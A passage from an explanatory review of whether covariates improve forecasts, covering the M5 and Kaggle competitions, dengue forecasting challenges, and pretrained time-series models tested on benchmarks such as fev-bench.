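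Kolassa also doubts that Walmart's sales are typical. Walmart relies on low everyday prices and runs few promotions, which makes its sales easier to forecast from their own past. Most retailers rely on promotions, which vary widely in type and effect, and a model without covariates cannot account for an upcoming promotion. The M5 results may therefore understate how much covariates can improve forecasts for other retailers, though they would also have more effects to estimate.

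### One model for many series

Nearly all the leading M5 methods were global models, which fit one set of parameters to many series at once. Most used LightGBM, a program that builds a long sequence of decision trees. Each tree splits the data on conditions such as whether the price is below its usual level, and each new tree corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. Such a model can capture a larger effect of price cuts at weekends without anyone specifying that combination, but it needs a lot of data to do so reliably.

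The winner, a South Korean student named YeonJun Im, trained 220 LightGBM models. Each model covered either all the products in a store or only those in a single category or department of that store. The forecast for each product was the plain average of six models' forecasts. The models' inputs included past sales, prices, events, SNAP days and identifiers for the product and store.

Sharing parameters across series reduces the estimation error that covariates add, because each coefficient is estimated from more observations. Suppose the planner finds the same 20 covariates for ten countries, each with 40 years of data. If the effects are the same everywhere and the countries are independent, the pooled regression has 400 observations for 20 coefficients. By the earlier formula, estimation adds 20/379, or about 5%, to the noise variance, compared with 105% for one country alone. With 100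 countries, it adds 0.5%.

In practice the effects will differ between countries. Let τ² be the variance of a coefficient's true value across countries, and suppose again that the covariates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. With a large number of countries, the two approaches add the following to the expected squared error:

$$\text{pooled: } p\,\tau^2 \qquad\qquad \text{separate: } \frac{p\,\sigma^2}{n-p-1}$$

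Pooling is more accurate than separate regressions when τ², the variance of the effects between countries, is below σ²/(n − p − 1). When the series are short, the effects can therefore differ much more between countries before pooling becomes less accurate. With 20 covariates, the limit on the standard deviation of the effects is 0.23σ for 40 observations and 0.02σ for 1,900.

A global model can beat separate models even when the series have nothing in common. In the earlier example with evenly spread signal, each coefficient was about 0.16σ. If the effects were that large in every country but positive or negative at random, pooling would still beat separate least-squares regressions, because the pooled coefficients would average out near zero and the forecast would be close to the historical average. A global model that beats separate models therefore still needs to be compared with a simple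 benchmark.

Correlated noise limits the benefit. Suppose all the series share the same covariate values, as all stores share the date of the Super Bowl, and the noise in any two series has a correlation of r. With m series, pooling multiplies the error from estimating the coefficients by

$$r+\frac{1-r}{m}$$

If r is 0.3, pooling 100 series cuts the added error to 31% of its original size, and pooling more cannot reduce it below 30%.

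Even with 1,913 days of data, the M5 series are short for estimating the effects of annual events. The Super Bowl took place six times in that period, so an estimate of its effect from one series rests on six observations and adds about a sixth of the noise variance to the squared error on that day. A global model can reduce this error by pooling the same six Super Bowls across thousands of series. But if cold weather kept shoppers at home for one of them, it probably affected sales of many products at once, and pooling those products would not average that effect out.

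The leading methods improved most on bottom-up smoothing when they forecast aggregated sales. The average error of the 50 best entries was 40% lower than that of smoothing for total sales, but only about 3% lower for individual products, whether measured across all stores, within a state or in one store. So even global models that used prices, events and past sales improved only slightly on smoothing for the most detailed series.

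### Six competitions on Kaggle

Bojer and Meldgaard (2021), in *Kaggle forecasting competitions*, review six earlier contests on Kaggle, the website that also hosted M5. All six used daily or weekly data from businesses or websites.

| Competition | Series | Observations per series | Covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart store sales (2014) | 3,331 | 143 weeks | Markdowns, holidays, temperature, fuel price, consumer prices, unemployment |
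| Walmart in stormy weather (2015) | 255 | 851–1,011 days | Weather |
| Rossmann drugstores (2015) | 1,115 | 942 days | Promotions, closures, holidays, weather, Google searches |
| Wikipedia page views (2017) | About 145,000 | 970 days | None |
| Favorita groceries (2018) | About 210,000 | 1,684 days | Promotions, holidays, events, oil price |
| Recruit restaurants (2018) | 821 | 478 days | Reservations, holidays |

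They conclude that combinations of global models tend to be more accurate than models fitted to one series at a time, and that boosted decision trees and neural networks do well. This agrees with M5, although Makridakis and colleagues report that statistical methods had done well in the early Kaggle contests. The winning entries in both 2018 contests were based on LightGBM.

These results do not show that every covariate in the table was useful. The Wikipedia contest had no covariates, so any advantage of global models there must have come from shared patterns in the page views. The table also mixes covariates of very different quality. A restaurant already has some of next week's reservations, and a shop plans its own promotions and closures. Forecasters have to predict the weather, the oil price and the unemployment rate, and the last two change so slowly that daily sales may already reflect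 them.

The first Walmart contest is closest to the planner's situation. Its data cover 143 weeks, less than three years, so each holiday occurs only two or three times in each series, and the forecasts ran up to 39 weeks ahead. A model fitted to a single department could not reliably separate the effect of Thanksgiving from whatever else happened in those weeks. Data from other departments and stores could help, but they covered the same few Thanksgivings.

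Bojer and Meldgaard excluded a seventh contest, about deliveries of bakery products, because no series had more than seven weekly observations, which they considered unsuitable for time-series forecasting. A global model could still learn from differences between products and shops, but that is closer to estimating a typical level than to forecasting a series from its past.

### Dengue

Climate data did not improve dengue forecasts in a project that the US government launched in 2015, even though they are among the best-justified covariates in any of these competitions. Dengue is a viral disease spread by mosquitoes, and both the virus and the mosquitoes respond to temperature and rain.

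*An open challenge to advance probabilistic forecasting for dengue epidemics* (Johansson and colleagues, 2019) reports on forecasts by 16 teams for San Juan in Puerto Rico and Iquitos in Peru. The teams forecast the total number of cases and the height and week of the peak for four seasons in each city. On average, models that included biologically meaningful data and mechanisms had less skill than models that did not. Forecasts that averaged several models consistently did better than forecasts from individual models.

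Each season has only one total and one peak, so even a long weekly record provides few observations of either. The record began in 1990 for San Juan and in 2000 for Iquitos, and the test seasons started in 2009, so the teams had 19 seasons for San Juan and nine for Iquitos. By the earlier formula, a covariate must account for more than 5.6% of the variance between seasons to improve a forecast based on 19 seasons, and more than 12.5% with nine. Three covariates fitted to nine seasons would add 60% to the noise variance. These figures apply to a regression with one observation per season. Teams that modelled the weekly cases had more data, but neighbouring weeks of an epidemic are far from independent.

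Data from more places can make up for a shortage of seasons. If temperature accounts for 5% of the variance between seasons, it becomes worth including after 21 seasons in one city, but three seasons from each of ten independent cities would also be enough. But neighbouring cities share much of their weather and many of their epidemics, so a forecaster would need more of them than if they were independent.

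Teams in Brazil's 2024 and 2025 dengue forecasting challenges forecast weekly cases for whole states and could use climate data in their models. The challenges offered more places to learn from and a more favourable setting for climate covariates than two cities did. But the teams' models also differed in many other ways, so we can't tell from their ranking alone how much the climate data contributed.

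Timing may also explain the poor results in San Juan and Iquitos. Warm or wet weather takes weeks to months to affect the number of cases, because mosquitoes have to breed and infections have to spread. Recent weather can therefore help forecast cases for the next month or two, but a forecast of the whole season, made at its start, depends mostly on weather that has not happened yet. A model that uses the wrong lag between weather and cases, or tries many lags and keeps the best, loses even the short-range benefit.

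Averaging is a less convincing explanation for success with climate data, because it also improved the forecasts in the 2015 project, where models with climate data did worse. If a combined forecast that includes climate models wins a later contest, it might also have won without the climate data.

### Comparing models that differ in more than covariates

The same problem affects most competition results. Unlike the smoothing benchmark, the M5 winner used decision trees, pooled the series, averaged six models and included prices and events. Its 22.4% improvement over the benchmark is the joint effect of all these choices. Makridakis and colleagues note that all the winning methods used external information, and take this as one sign that such information is important. But thousands of teams that lost to the benchmark had access to the same information. Refitting the winning models without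 prices and events would be a much better test of whether they improved the forecasts.

Matthias Anderer, the runner-up in M5, used LightGBM models with calendar effects and prices but no past sales. He then adjusted their forecasts to match those of a neural network that used only past sales. The final accuracy depended on both models, which makes it hard to separate the contribution of the covariates from that of past sales.

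Comparing teams that used covariates with teams that did not is especially unreliable when few teams take part. Suppose 12 of the 24 teams in the second tourism competition had used covariates, that the covariates made no difference, and that differences in skill gave the teams' errors a standard deviation of 10%. The average errors of the two groups would then typically differ by about 4%, and a gap of up to 8% would not be unusual. Skilled teams may also be more likely to collect extra data, which would make the covariates look useful even if they were not.

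Even the best comparisons cover short periods. The M5 scores come from a single 28-day period in May and June 2016, with three special events. Total sales are one series, so the 25.5% improvement is based on 28 forecasts made from the same starting date. If a model overestimated the level of sales at the start, its forecasts were probably too high on most of the 28 days. Having thousands of product series does not solve this problem, because they all cover the same four weeks.

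### Where covariates helped

The gains in these competitions came mostly from covariates whose values the forecasters already had and which carried information that the target's own past lacked. Examples are SNAP days, holidays and the flights of the past few months. A borrowed or revised economic series rarely meets both conditions. In the tourism regressions, which used past values, the benefit lasted only two quarters.

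The amount of data per coefficient also mattered. The M5 benchmarks had about 1,000 days for each added coefficient, and the global models drew on thousands of related series. The tourism regressions began with a little over 90 quarters for each country and many candidate terms. Selecting among those terms made the forecasts worse until the researchers averaged over many versions of the selection.

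How much covariates help also depends on how far the data are aggregated. The covariates that greatly improved the forecast of Walmart's total sales did nothing for single products, because adding up thousands of products cancels much of their separate noise and leaves the shared effects of holidays and SNAP days. The planner's national consumption figure has the advantage of being a total too, but it is yearly, and the effects of holidays and cold weeks that would help a daily forecast largely disappear in a yearly sum.

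Of the series in these competitions, the 518 yearly tourism series are the most like the planner's 40 yearly figures, and the no-change forecast was hard to beat on them. The planner could get closer to the conditions of M5 by collecting monthly consumption data, or data from other countries with similar climates and industries, and fitting one model to all of it. This would probably improve the forecast more than adding a twenty-first covariate.

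## Pretrained forecasting models that take covariates

A planner who cannot collect data from other countries can instead use a model that its developers have already fitted to millions of series from many fields. The planner supplies the 40 years of consumption and the covariates, and the model returns a forecast. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) calls this zero-shot forecasting, meaning prediction without estimating any parameters for the target series. With a global model, the forecaster still has to fit the parameters to the data set being used.

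### From history to forecast

Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026), in *t0*, describe one family of these models. The first, t0-alpha, has 102 million parameters and works as follows:

1. It puts every series on a common scale and cuts it into patches of 32 time steps. The planner's 40 years would take up two patches, with 24 steps left blank.
2. It converts each patch into a list of numbers and adds a marker for the role of the series, which can be the target, a covariate known only for the past, or a known-future covariate.
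3. It passes the patches through 24 layers, which update each patch with weighted averages of information from other patches. In 16 layers the averages run over time within one series. In the other eight they run across series at the same point in time, which lets the covariates influence the forecast.
4. It outputs five quantiles for each future step, which are values that the outcome should fall below 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the time.

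The weights in step 3 depend on the data, so a covariate that moved with the target in the past can have more influence than one that did not. The parameters used to compute these weights from the data stay fixed.

Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026), in *The Simulacrum*, explain what training achieves. Let Π be the distribution of processes that generated the training series. With squared error as the measure, training searches for the forecasting rule F that minimizes

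$$E_{\omega\sim\Pi}\;E_{\omega}\Big[\big(y_{n+1}-F(\text{history})\big)^2\Big]$$

where ω is one process drawn from Π. The best rule is the Bayesian forecast with Π as the prior. Pretraining is therefore another way to get shrinkage, with the prior taken from other series.

Suppose the training data were simulations of the planner's earlier example, with 40 observations and a weak signal spread evenly over 20 covariates. The ideal pretrained model would then forecast about as well as ridge regression with the best penalty, which had an excess error of 0.28σ², compared with 1.05σ² for least squares. The planner would not have to choose a penalty, but there would still be some excess error, because only the 40 years of data contain information about how the gas price affects consumption in this country.

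### Dependence on the training data

A prior helps only if it suits the series. If the coefficients in the training data varied much more than the planner's, the model would shrink too little, like ridge regression with too small a penalty. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues, 2025) found that zero-shot accuracy depends heavily on which fields the training data cover.

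Training data with covariates are scarce. In t0-alpha's collection of real series, covariates account for about a sixth of the values, so Meyer and colleagues added simulated series with covariates. These made up 40% of the series drawn in the last phase of training. Some include decoy covariates with no signal, which should train the model to give such covariates little weight. *CITRAS-FM* (2026) makes artificial covariates from components of the target. Because all of these covariates are informative, a model trained mostly on them might learn to rely on covariates too much.

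Early pretrained models made little use of covariates. In *TFMAdapter*, Dange and Sarawagi (2025) gave the model Moirai the true future values of the target as a covariate, and it still failed to forecast them accurately. They added a small model, fitted to the history of the series being forecast, that combines the pretrained forecast with the covariates. This improved the forecasts by 24–27%, but the added model again has to estimate the covariates' effects from a short record.

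### Gains from covariates on fev-bench

Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, compared pretrained models on 100 forecasting tasks, 42 of which have covariates that vary over time. They summarize the results with a skill score:

$$S=1-\left(\prod_{r=1}^{R}\frac{E_r}{B_r}\right)^{1/R}$$

Eᵣ is the model's error on task r, Bᵣ is the error of the seasonal naive forecast, and R is the number of tasks. The error measure covers nine quantiles, so it also reflects how well the model quantifies uncertainty. A score of 40% means the model's error is typically 40% below the seasonal naive forecast's. A model that halves the seasonal naive forecast's error on one task and doubles it on another scores zero over those two tasks.

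On the 42 tasks, covariates raised the skill of Amazon's Chronos-2 from 40.9% to 47.0%, and that of TabPFN-TS, an adaptation of a model for tabular data, from 34.1% to 42.5%. This reduced their errors by about 10% and 13%, respectively. Each comparison uses the same model with and without the covariates, so it isolates their contribution much better than most competition results do. Chronos-2 is the stronger model overall, but *Investigating simple target-covariate relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS* (2026) found TabPFN-TS better on simple artificial relationships. The study suggests that this is because TabPFN-TS was trained on many simulated regression problems.

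Meyer and colleagues ran the same comparison for t0-alpha in September 2026:

| Covariates | Skill without | Skill with | Gain in points (95% interval) | Tasks improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known for the future | 36.7% | 43.0% | 6.3 (2.2 to 10.9) | 19 of 30 |
| Known only for the past | 32.9% | 35.6% | 2.7 (1.0 to 4.2) | 9 of 12 |

The intervals are probably too narrow, because their calculation treats the tasks as independent even though some use the same data at different frequencies. M5, for example, appears three times.

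Gains on individual tasks also differ widely from the average. Adding forecasts of load and of solar and wind generation cut the error for German electricity prices by 51%, and adding promotions, holidays and opening days cut it by 43% for daily sales at Rossmann drugstores. But forecasts got worse on 11 of the 30 tasks with known-future covariates, by 15% on one of them.

To check whether the model used the timing of the covariates, Meyer and colleagues shifted the two covariates in the German price task. A shift of 16 hours roughly doubled the error, to about the level with no covariates. Randomly reordering the hours also raised the error a lot, but it stayed below the level with no covariates. Meyer and colleagues attribute the remaining benefit to the covariates' general level. This is good evidence that the model responds to covariates hour by hour, but it comes from a single task with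 more than 50,000 hours of data and two very informative covariates.

### Covariates with new values

A planner may want to know what happens to consumption if the gas price rises far above its past range. *WHATIF-BENCH* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, October 2026) tested forecasts of this kind with simulations of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. Each series included several past events in which one to five covariates changed at once, and the models had to forecast the target during one more event. That event either repeated the covariate values of a past event or took them outside their past range. Skill here is the reduction in error relative to a no-change forecast.

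Skill hardly depended on the number of covariates when the event repeated old values, but it fell steeply with more covariates when the values were new. Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose language model that received the numbers as text, had a skill of 75% with one covariate and 19% with five. The best model with five covariates was t0-gamma, which is related to t0-alpha, at 27%. Linear regression fell from 12% to −50%, though it was a weak baseline because it ignored the target's own past.

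One possible explanation is that when an event repeats an old combination of values, a model can copy the target's earlier response without working out which covariate caused it. For a new combination, it needs each covariate's separate effect, which is hard to distinguish when all five covariates always moved together. Regression has the same problem with two nearly identical gas prices. Skill on new values improved with more past events, rising from 24% with one event to 58% with 64 for Claude, and from 6% to 35% for Chronos-2.

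In *CovNovBench*, Pan, Selvam and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness with histories of only 30 to 100 steps. They compared six pretrained models on medical and river data, with future covariate values that were familiar or new. New values increased the error in 52 of 54 comparisons. Some of this increase is unavoidable, since a patient's record cannot show the effect of a treatment the patient has never had.

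### Unreliable covariates

Errors in the covariates can also make a pretrained model less accurate. In *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026) used Chronos-2 to forecast electricity demand in New England a day ahead. The average error was 3.4% without future covariates and 1.9% with exact ones. It was 2.8% when they added noise about as large as the errors of a simple covariate forecast, and 9.1% when the noise was five times as large.

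The model could not have detected the noise from its inputs, because the past covariate values were exact and only the future ones were noisy. As with a regression, using archived covariate forecasts as the history may help.

Training can also make a model less dependent on its covariates. In *Exogenous Dropout*, Hu and Ai (2026) gave each covariate a 30% chance of being set to zero for its whole length at every training step, and scaled up the others to compensate. They tested this in July 2026 on models trained separately for each data set, so the results may not carry over to pretrained ones. The table shows the change in mean squared error, relative to a model without covariates, for a network called DAG on electricity prices. Negative values are better.

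| Covariates in the test | Normal training | Training with dropped covariates |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | −27.5% | −26.1% |
| With added noise | +32.2% | +3.4% |
| Shifted in time | +24.8% | −7.9% |
| Missing | +23.7% | −4.3% |

The method greatly reduced the damage from bad covariates and cost very little accuracy with good ones. In a linear regression, its effect is easy to calculate. If q is the probability of dropping a covariate, the squared error averaged over all the random draws is

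$$\sum_t\Big(y_t-\sum_j b_jx_{jt}\Big)^2+\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_j b_j^2\sum_t x_{jt}^2$$

The second term is a ridge penalty. For 40 observations of uncorrelated covariates with variance 1, a q of 0.3 gives a penalty of about 17, which multiplies every coefficient by 0.7. In the earlier example where the signal is spread evenly, this would lower the excess error from 0.5σ² to 0.29σ². Randomly dropping covariates should therefore reduce overfitting as well as protect against faulty data, though in a neural network it is only approximately equivalent to a ridge penalty.

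### Short series with many irrelevant covariates

Few of these tests resemble the planner's problem. The table counts only covariates that vary over time.

| Test | Typical length of history | Covariates |
|---|---|---|
| Four yearly tasks in fev-bench | 21–74 years | 0 |
| M5 monthly sales in fev-bench | 58 months | 8 |
| Walmart weekly sales in fev-bench | 143 weeks | 10 |
| Rohlik weekly sales in fev-bench | 150 weeks | 14 |
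| WhatIf-Bench | 1,024 to about 8,000 steps | 1–5 |
| The planner | 40 years | 20 |

The closest match is the monthly M5 task, on which covariates changed t0-alpha's error by less than 2%. A short history alone is not a serious problem. When Meyer and colleagues cut histories to the latest 64 values, the error for daily and slower series rose by only 3.7%, but their test did not include covariates.

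The benchmarks also provide little evidence on irrelevant covariates, because their designers mostly chose covariates with a plausible effect. Ashok and colleagues kept only tasks in which the covariates had a noticeable effect and left irrelevant ones to future work. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026) did test unrelated covariates, and the results differed greatly between models. Adding them hardly changed the error of Chronos-2 on series of pure noise. But adding unrelated random walks as covariates raised another model's error on a random walk from about that of the no-change forecast to nearly five times as much. Pretraining can evidently produce a model that ignores irrelevant covariates, but it does not always do so.

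*Forecasting Commencing Enrolments Under Data Sparsity* (2026) applies pretrained models to a case much like the planner's, with yearly student numbers and several covariates. However, it has so few yearly forecasts to test that it can hardly establish whether the covariates help. The planner could also still overfit when choosing covariates. Trying 50 sets of them in a pretrained model and keeping the best would fit noise, even though the model's parameters never change.

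#### Test data in the training data

A pretrained model may do well on a test because the test series were in its training data. Developers who submit a model to fev-bench must declare any overlap, and the benchmark replaces the affected scores with those of an older model. Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS have no declared overlap. For t0-alpha, Meyer and colleagues declare overlap on eight tasks, including some from M5 and Favorita, which are also in their comparison of forecasts with and without covariates. The effect on the measured gain from covariates is unclear, since training on a series could improve both forecasts. Their newer model, t0-beta, was trained on none of the benchmark's data sets and reached a skill of 46.2% on the 42 tasks, so a model can do well without overlap.

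The planner's own rolling-origin evaluation has the same weakness. National consumption figures are public, and a model released in 2026 may have trained on them, or on figures from neighbouring countries that went through the same recessions. Starting the test from an earlier year does not remove that information from the model's parameters. Only forecasts for years after the model's release are certain to avoid this problem, and the planner gets just one such forecast a year.
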